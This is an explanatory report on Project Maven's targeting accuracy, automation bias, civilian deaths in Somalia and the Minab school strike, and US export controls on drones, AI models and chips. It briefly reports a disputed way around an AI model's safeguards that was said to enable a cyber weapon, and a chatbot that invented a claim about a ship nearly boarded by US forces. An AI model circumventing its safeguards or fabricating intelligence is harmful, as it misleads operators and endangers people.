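A hit rate doesn't measure how often attacks hit things that should not have been attacked. According to published figures, Maven's detectors perform worse than human analysts, and experiments suggest that people often accept bad advice from a machine. In Somalia, American strikes killed more civilians after Maven came into use, though the software may have had little to do with it. In the Iranian city of Minab, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a school that a military database wrongly listed as a base. Some officials also blame the strike on too much trust in Maven.

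### Why a good detector can produce a bad list

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone's camera passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 90 military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones, 585 in all. Only about 15% of the flagged vehicles are military.

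An analyst then reviews the flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. The quality of the final list depends mostly on how many false ones the analyst rejects.

| | Military vehicles on the list | Civilian vehicles on the list | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After a reviewer who rejects 90% of false flags | About 86 | About 50 | 63% |
| After a reviewer who rejects half of false flags | About 86 | About 248 | 26% |

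Most of the detector's flags are false because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. A detector that works well in a tank battle can therefore do badly over a city.

An accuracy score can hide this problem. The detector in the example classifies about 95% of the vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

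A second reviewer as careful as the first would raise the share of real targets from 63% to about 94%, if the two made their mistakes independently.

### Maven against human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

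The first generation of models did worse, scoring below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

The 60% figure can't be applied to the vehicle example because it doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. Overlooking four tanks in ten is a nuisance to the army using the model, but mislabeling four tractors in ten as tanks endangers farmers. The published comparison also omits how long the analysts had for each picture and how many pictures contained targets.

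Software that is less accurate than a person can still find more targets, because it can search far more pictures. Suppose an analyst has time to search 100 pictures, each showing one launcher, and finds 84 of the launchers. Software that searches 10,000 such pictures and finds 60% of the launchers will find 6,000. It will probably also produce many more false alarms than the analyst, and somebody has to check them.

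The figures are also old for this technology. Companies have retrained Maven's models since, so the versions that American forces used in Iran may have been considerably better. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison with human analysts. The problem doesn't seem to have disappeared, though. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. That is one developer's estimate for drones, and it concerns missed targets, not civilians whom the software mistakes for soldiers.

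### Do people follow the machine's advice?

People can accept a machine's advice too readily, a habit psychologists call *automation bias*. They can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how reliable they said the adviser was, and counted how often people switched.

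The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If armed forces give sceptics a short course on a new system, they might come to trust it too much, but Horowitz and Kahn can't show this because they compared different people and didn't train anyone.

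In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 558 people. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemy fighters and civilians, identified one from memory and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases.

Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the machine disagrees half the time, and the person gives way in two out of three disagreements. The person's success rate drops to about 57%, because giving way spoils a right answer more often than it corrects a mistake.

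Participants in these experiments came from the public, and no real person would die if they were wrong. Officers have training, rules and colleagues, which might make them more careful, but they also have superiors who want results quickly. Paul Lushenko (2023), an American army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare*. He found that they could support using AI-enhanced weapons they did not trust. A survey of attitudes can't measure how many wrongly flagged targets a tired officer would approve.

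Real operations provide examples of both mistakes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. Yet the analysts who first tried Maven in Somalia soon gave up on it, and soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. Perhaps people reject a machine when they can easily see its mistakes, such as a box flickering on a screen, and defer to it when they can't. The experiments fit this explanation reasonably well, since Holbrook's participants could check the robot only against a fading memory.

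### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined whether civilian deaths fell in Somalia after the US military introduced the Maven software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Deaths might have fallen if Maven made strikes more precise, as its supporters say. He wrote the study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

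Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, and the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
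| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths was due to the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 were due to a higher average death toll per strike.

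The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), an increase that could easily be chance. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time.

A lot else changed in Somalia around the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. The looser rules were also in force for about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the two periods even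 harder to compare.

The main problem is that outsiders don't know which strikes used Maven. Shabibi notes that the number of such strikes is classified, and if the analysts stopped using the first models soon after receiving them, most of the 153 strikes may not have involved the software. Comparing Somalia with Iraq and Syria wouldn't solve the problem, because Maven reached all three countries in the same month.

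Shabibi acknowledges these limits. The study is weak evidence that Maven caused civilian deaths, but it fairly challenges the claim that Maven prevented them, since Maven's supporters have published no comparable figures showing a fall. Faster targeting could also lead to more deaths by making more strikes possible, even if no single strike were less careful. Maven was meant to find more targets, so the rise in strikes is at least consistent with its purpose.

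### How reliable the Somalia counts are

Casualty counts in Somalia are uncertain because many strikes happen where journalists can't safely go. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had by then recorded 204 attacks that the United States acknowledged, or 280 including alleged ones. Only 31 of the 61 events in which American forces had allegedly harmed civilians had been confirmed by the US military or rated "fair" by Airwars. A "fair" rating means that Airwars found at least two credible sources.

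Casualty counts depend heavily on which claims are included. An older version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Shabibi's minimum for four of those years is 104, more than the lower estimate for the entire campaign. His figures cover alleged strikes, so they probably include weaker claims. An article in Hiiraan Online criticises some of these attributions because a local report may mention only "international partners" without naming the United States. Collection methods may also have changed between the two periods, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information and Airwars later took it over and refined it.

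The military's own counts are probably too low. US Africa Command said that an August 2018 strike killed four militants and harmed no civilians. The Intercept (2019) obtained the internal assessment, which dismissed claims of civilian deaths but raised doubts about how the command decided such cases. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that another strike that year killed a woman and a child but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Both strikes came after Maven was introduced, but these accounts don't connect them to the software.

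A similar study of recent years would be harder to do because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to Antiwar.com's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The command carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, nearly twice the previous record of 63 from 2019, according to the same outlet's *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (2026). It had announced at least 104 more by the start of December 2026.

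Shabibi's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. American commanders generally present AI as an aid to judgement. According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI helps leaders sift data and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Neither statement included data on civilian harm.

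Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which reporters do know that Maven was involved. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR that he was driving home from work with two friends when the strike killed them and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection, and the mistake was about who was in it.

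### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent.

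The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. By early 2016 it had separate entrances, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A 2018 picture shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

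At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times described the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly cleared AI of blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise said the first speculation about AI was wrong.

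In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a more complicated account, which Torpey summarises. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra checks.

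Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that a useful check was missing in February.

These accounts are compatible if "AI played a part" can mean different things. There is no public evidence that a vision model misidentified the school as a base. People had put the wrong label in the database years earlier. According to unnamed officials, however, Maven recommended the site, and its users checked less because they trusted it. It is much harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of a similar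 location error, without any such software. But planners assembling a shorter list by hand might have left the school off it or looked at a recent picture.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica reports that Trump administration officials had sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths the year before. Because the software, the pace and the cuts coincided, it is hard to separate their effects at Minab, much as in Somalia.

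The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility. In March, Trump said he thought Iran had done it, while a US official told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun, according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In July, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but still had not published a final account. The inquiry remained unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg thought the people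 who approved the strike had been too trusting.

UN investigators treated the failure as the attacker's responsibility, regardless of the software's role. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

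### The September 2026 hearing

That same week, on 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed human control at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a body of the US House of Representatives that can hold hearings but can't pass laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

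Witnesses at a hearing warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were worried about both systems that recommend targets and weapons that attack on their own. The experiments on deference and the accounts of Minab give their warning some support. But the witnesses included no one from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing produced arguments about oversight and no new measurements of it.

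One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later made a different criticism in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He said that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate detector could help an army strike targets faster without bringing it closer to victory, and neither accuracy tests nor counts of civilian deaths would reveal that.

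### Tests against casualty records

An experiment can isolate a cause that a casualty record can't. Because Holbrook and colleagues had the robot disagree at random, they could be fairly sure that its advice changed people's minds. In Somalia, no one assigned Maven to some strikes and withheld it from others, so its effects are mixed up with those of the new rules. But participants in an experiment don't face a commander who wants 1,000 targets by morning or work from a database that is years out of date. A laboratory test could easily have missed what went wrong in Minab, because researchers normally give participants accurate background information.

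Casualty records also leave out near misses. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. Nobody died, so the episode would not appear in any count of civilian harm, although it could have had far worse consequences than most mistaken strikes.

Armies could collect better evidence without waiting for another disaster. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. In an exercise with real officers working at a realistic pace, an army could add known civilian vehicles and out-of-date records to the queue of targets and count how many the officers approve. This would measure the share of mistaken flags that reviewers reject, which is the number that matters most in the vehicle example.

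The most useful step for studying real strikes would be to record which ones used the software and when each unit first received it. Researchers could then use those records to compare units that had Maven with similar units that didn't yet have it, under the same rules and in the same months. The comparison would also need honest counts of the dead, which Africa Command no longer publishes.

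## How export rules classify drones, AI models and chips

Export officials have to classify a drone or an AI model before it leaves the country, usually long before there is any record of its use in war. They rely on its technical features and on what the seller knows about the buyer. This works tolerably well for drones, and since August 2026 the United States has let most small camera drones be exported without a licence. Software has been harder to classify. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use them, and withdrew the order 18 days later.

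### Control lists and end-use controls

Governments usually keep two control lists. A munitions list covers items made for armed forces, such as tanks, missiles and armed drones. A dual-use list covers items with both civilian and military uses, such as good thermal cameras and fast chips. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use list.

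The Commerce Department's list also includes military items that officials consider too minor for the munitions list. Lawyers call these the "600 series", after their numbering. An unarmed drone built for an army may be one of them. Exporters can normally send items on neither list almost anywhere.

End-use controls cover some items that the lists leave out. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows the buyer intends a prohibited use, or if the government has told it there is a risk of one. The EU applies such a rule to unlisted goods that may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The United States has several such rules, including one for military users in certain countries and a stricter one for military intelligence.

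An exporter can easily check a listed feature, such as a drone's endurance, but that doesn't show whether the buyer is a farmer or an army. End-use controls target the army itself, but they can fail if buyers lie about who they are or resell the goods.

### Wassenaar and the EU's "500 series"

Most countries with advanced industries base their export control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states have coordinated their controls since 1996. It has a munitions list and a dual-use list, which are legally binding only where a member has written them into its own law. Russia is a member, but China is not. Because members change the lists only by consensus, Russia can veto additions, even though its arms industry is a main target of export controls. It has blocked most proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

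Other members have responded by acting on their own. In 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's dual-use list that Wassenaar and similar groups had failed to adopt. It numbered them separately, as a "500 series", which distinguishes them from internationally agreed entries. The additions include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced chips, but not translation software or targeting models.

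A country can tighten controls faster by acting alone, but a buyer who can't get a licence there may find a seller in another country. Members of an export control regime can also act alone to loosen controls, as the United States did with drones.

### What changes the answer for a 40-minute drone

An American company might make a drone with an ordinary camera that can fly for 40 minutes, well out of its pilot's sight. Until this year, the company needed a licence to sell it to most countries if it could also fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. The flight-time and wind tests came from Wassenaar's list. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed companies to export commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. In August, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) raised the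 endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours and dropped the wind test.

Exporters can now send the 40-minute drone to most destinations without a licence. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, lists the exceptions as Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the sanctioned parts of Ukraine. Small changes to the drone can still affect whether it needs a licence.

| Drone | How American rules classify it | Does the exporter need a licence? |
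|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes' endurance, ordinary camera | Dual-use, with only anti-terrorism controls | Not for most countries |
| The same drone with a controlled thermal camera | Dual-use, with national security controls | Yes, except for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom |
| A drone with a range of 300 km or more | Dual-use, with missile technology controls | Usually, though some allies may qualify for an exception |
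| The 40-minute drone with a feature that only a military customer needs | Possibly a military aircraft | Usually, if a review confirms the military classification |

The control is meant to restrict the thermal camera, which a buyer could remove from an exported drone. Steptoe, another law firm, quotes the bureau's explanation that adversaries might otherwise get sensitive optics by buying cheap drones. Certain lasers and navigation sensors affect a drone's classification in the same way.

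A drone that can fly for 40 minutes would have to average 450 km/h to cover 300 km, so range rarely matters for small camera drones. It can matter for a winged drone that stays under the three-hour limit, because one that cruises at 110 km/h for two hours and 50 minutes covers about 310 km.

The test for military features depends on the market. If a maker adds even one feature for a military customer, however minor, that it would not also include for civilian buyers, the bureau says the drone needs a review as a possible military aircraft. Software that steers a drone into a target would probably count, since civilian buyers don't want it. Resistance to jamming may not, because Skydio now sells jamming-resistant drones to commercial and public-safety customers. Once civilians want a feature too, it is no longer a sign of military design, even though it could be just as useful in a war.

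The bureau kept its military end-use controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, companies selling these drones in Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela have to confirm that no military user will get them. Some short-flight drones face tighter rules than before. They used to fall below the list's thresholds, but the new entry includes them and so subjects them to the military end-use checks. For example, a company that sells a 25-minute survey drone to a Chinese farm now has to make sure that it isn't supplying the Chinese army.

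These checks cover only a few countries. In most others, an army can apparently buy a drone that flies for 40 minutes, and the list can't prevent soldiers from attaching a grenade to it. The bureau's main argument for accepting this is that foreign companies already sell similar drones. That seems right, given how many DJI Mavics have flown in Ukraine. An American licence requirement would have cost American companies some sales without making small drones scarce.

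Under the same changes, much civilian drone software, including updates to a drone's operating software, no longer needs a licence for most destinations (Lester, 2026, *BIS eases US export controls on drones*).

### The control on software for satellite pictures

The United States has tried a control list for image-recognition software too. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. Officials gave the entry the number 0D521. It covered software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures, which is close to what Project Maven's contractors were doing. To fall under the control, a program had to do four things:

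1. let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface
2. adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
3. train a deep convolutional network on them, along with examples of other things
4. use the trained network to find the object in pictures by matching its rotational pattern

The control did not cover a program that met only three of these conditions, so a developer could avoid it by having users type commands instead of clicking on pictures. The third condition also soon became outdated. Nine months after the rule took effect, Dosovitskiy and colleagues published their transformer for images, which has no convolutional network. The narrow wording spared most civilian software, including tools for finding weeds, but it covered only one way of building a detector, and an army could use another.

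The bureau had put the software in a temporary category, where an entry lasts a year unless officials extend it, and planned to propose a permanent control to Wassenaar. It extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations updated in June 2026, still shows the entry but gives 6 January 2023 as the date it would lapse without a renewal or a new classification. The copy records no later renewal, so the control seems to have expired, although an exporter who finds the entry there could easily take it for current law.

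### The control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader control, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

American export law generally does not control published information, so the entry excluded published weights. It therefore could not have stopped a project like ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Meta's published weights. The entry was aimed at the theft and transfer of the strongest secret models, and it did not affect a foreign army that could make do with an older open one.

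Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, according to JD Supra, but they never had to comply because the Trump administration announced two days before that date that it would rescind the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, although several lawyers have since written as if the control ended with the announcement. The bureau formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

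So when officials became alarmed about an AI model in June 2026, they had no working list entry for it.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, available only to a small group of users. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026, as essentially the same model with added safeguards. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show such models to the government before release. Anthropic had given officials a preview.

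At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

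The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. No earlier notice of this kind had been as broad. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has often used such notices to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, the military-intelligence clause, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared that Anthropic's models could reach such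 services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Such a clause would fit a Chinese intelligence unit that wanted to sort intercepted messages, but it is a strange basis for cutting off a lawyer in Toronto. End-use controls are normally narrower than control lists because they single out certain users or purposes. Here the department used one to cover a whole product and nearly everyone outside the United States.

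In practice, the order affected Americans too. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The trigger seems to have been a worry about hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could find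 them.

Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government has published neither the demonstration nor its own assessment. The congressional *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the department did such assessments. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because "is informed" letters don't require it (S&P Global, 2026). Some people suspected a different motive, since Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

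The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not apply to Fable 5, which the public had been using. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

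According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these promises.

The order quickly got promises from the company, but whether it kept anything from a foreign intelligence service is unknown. Asked what would make the next company come forward under the voluntary scheme, Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. But Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concludes that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds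 one.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose an officer in a foreign army pastes an intercepted message into Fable and gets back an English translation. The model's weights stay on a server in the United States, which the officer has used for a few seconds. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might call the export: the weights, the output and the access itself.

Model weights are the easiest to classify under export law, since anyone who has them has the technology. But a control on weights wouldn't restrict the officer, who never gets them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might fix the safeguards.

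The officer does receive the output, but American law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Instructions for a cyber weapon might well qualify, but a translated message wouldn't, nor would most of what people ask Claude for. Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no controlled items that the models would help anyone make or use.

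That leaves access, which is what the order restricted. The main difficulty is that the bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's server is not an export if no code or controlled technology changes hands. The law also treats a "release" of technology to foreigners inside the United States as an export to their home country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has said merely potential access doesn't count as a release.

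The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's replies to an enormous number of questions. Enough access could amount to having a rough copy of the existing model. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary programs. A skilled person can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly without a new rule.

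Congress seems to have shared these doubts. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use of controlled technology. Members would have had little need for the bill if the bureau already had that power. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. Based on the published arguments, the case against treating access as an export looks stronger, especially for people inside the United States.

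Legion LegalTech, a company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which restored their access but left unsettled whether a prompt sent from Toronto is an export.

The legal argument matters for military uses because language models are mostly provided as a service. If a government controls only the transfer of model weights, a foreign army that cannot get a copy of a model can still use it through a web page.

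### Renting chips in another country

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around the limits on shipments.

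The rule measures computing power by total processing performance. For one chip this is

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 chips, since

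12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the units in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. A Chinese customer with 400 chips in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand would have 12,640,000 units if the sites were linked, and the supplier would need a licence.

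The rule also treats the old opinions on cloud computing differently from the June order. It attaches the licence to the chips, which nobody disputes are exportable goods, and makes licensing depend on who will rent them. It makes no general claim that renting a computer to somebody is an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

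This works best for chips that haven't shipped yet. For data centres that already serve such customers, the bureau has set a 90-day deadline, ending in mid-February 2027. An operator that misses it may "face future export restrictions", so its main reason to comply is its need for more chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about existing data centres could be challenged.

The rule has some large exceptions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption is a problem if Bareis and Bächle are right that military target selection is almost indistinguishable from such systems. An inspector would have to look at the data to tell them apart, because the chips and much of the software could be the same. The rule also requires licences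 for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk of resale. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

American policy on chip sales is more relaxed than the November rule might suggest. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected customers in China, in return for a share of the revenue. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule setting conditions for licensing such sales, including tests by an outside laboratory and a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy chips in China under licence, while a Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to rent it the same chips.

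### What a threshold of 760 chips misses

In *The LLM Mirage*, Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy focuses on the wrong part of AI technology, and they criticise the belief that a system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to build it. They give two counterexamples, neither of which needs a data centre. Ukrainian drones run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Someone in China has compiled Zhousidun, a set of labelled pictures for training a detector to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

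Some rough arithmetic supports them. The figures below assume H100-class chips working at 40% of their top speed where that matters.

| Job | Computing power | More than 760 chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original transformer to translate German | 8 older chips for 12 hours | No |
| Running a detector on a drone | One Jetson board | No |
| Training the DeepSeek model behind R1 | About 2.8 million chip-hours, or five months on 760 chips | Not if the developer can wait |
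| Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations | About ten years on 760 chips | Yes, in practice |

Gupta and Reddie estimate that a Jetson Orin has roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200, which has the same rating as an H100. That gives the board a rating of about 1,130. Reaching the new threshold would take more than 10,000 boards, and an army would spread them over 10,000 drones. The board's rating is also below 1,600, where the 2023 version of the controls on individual chips started.

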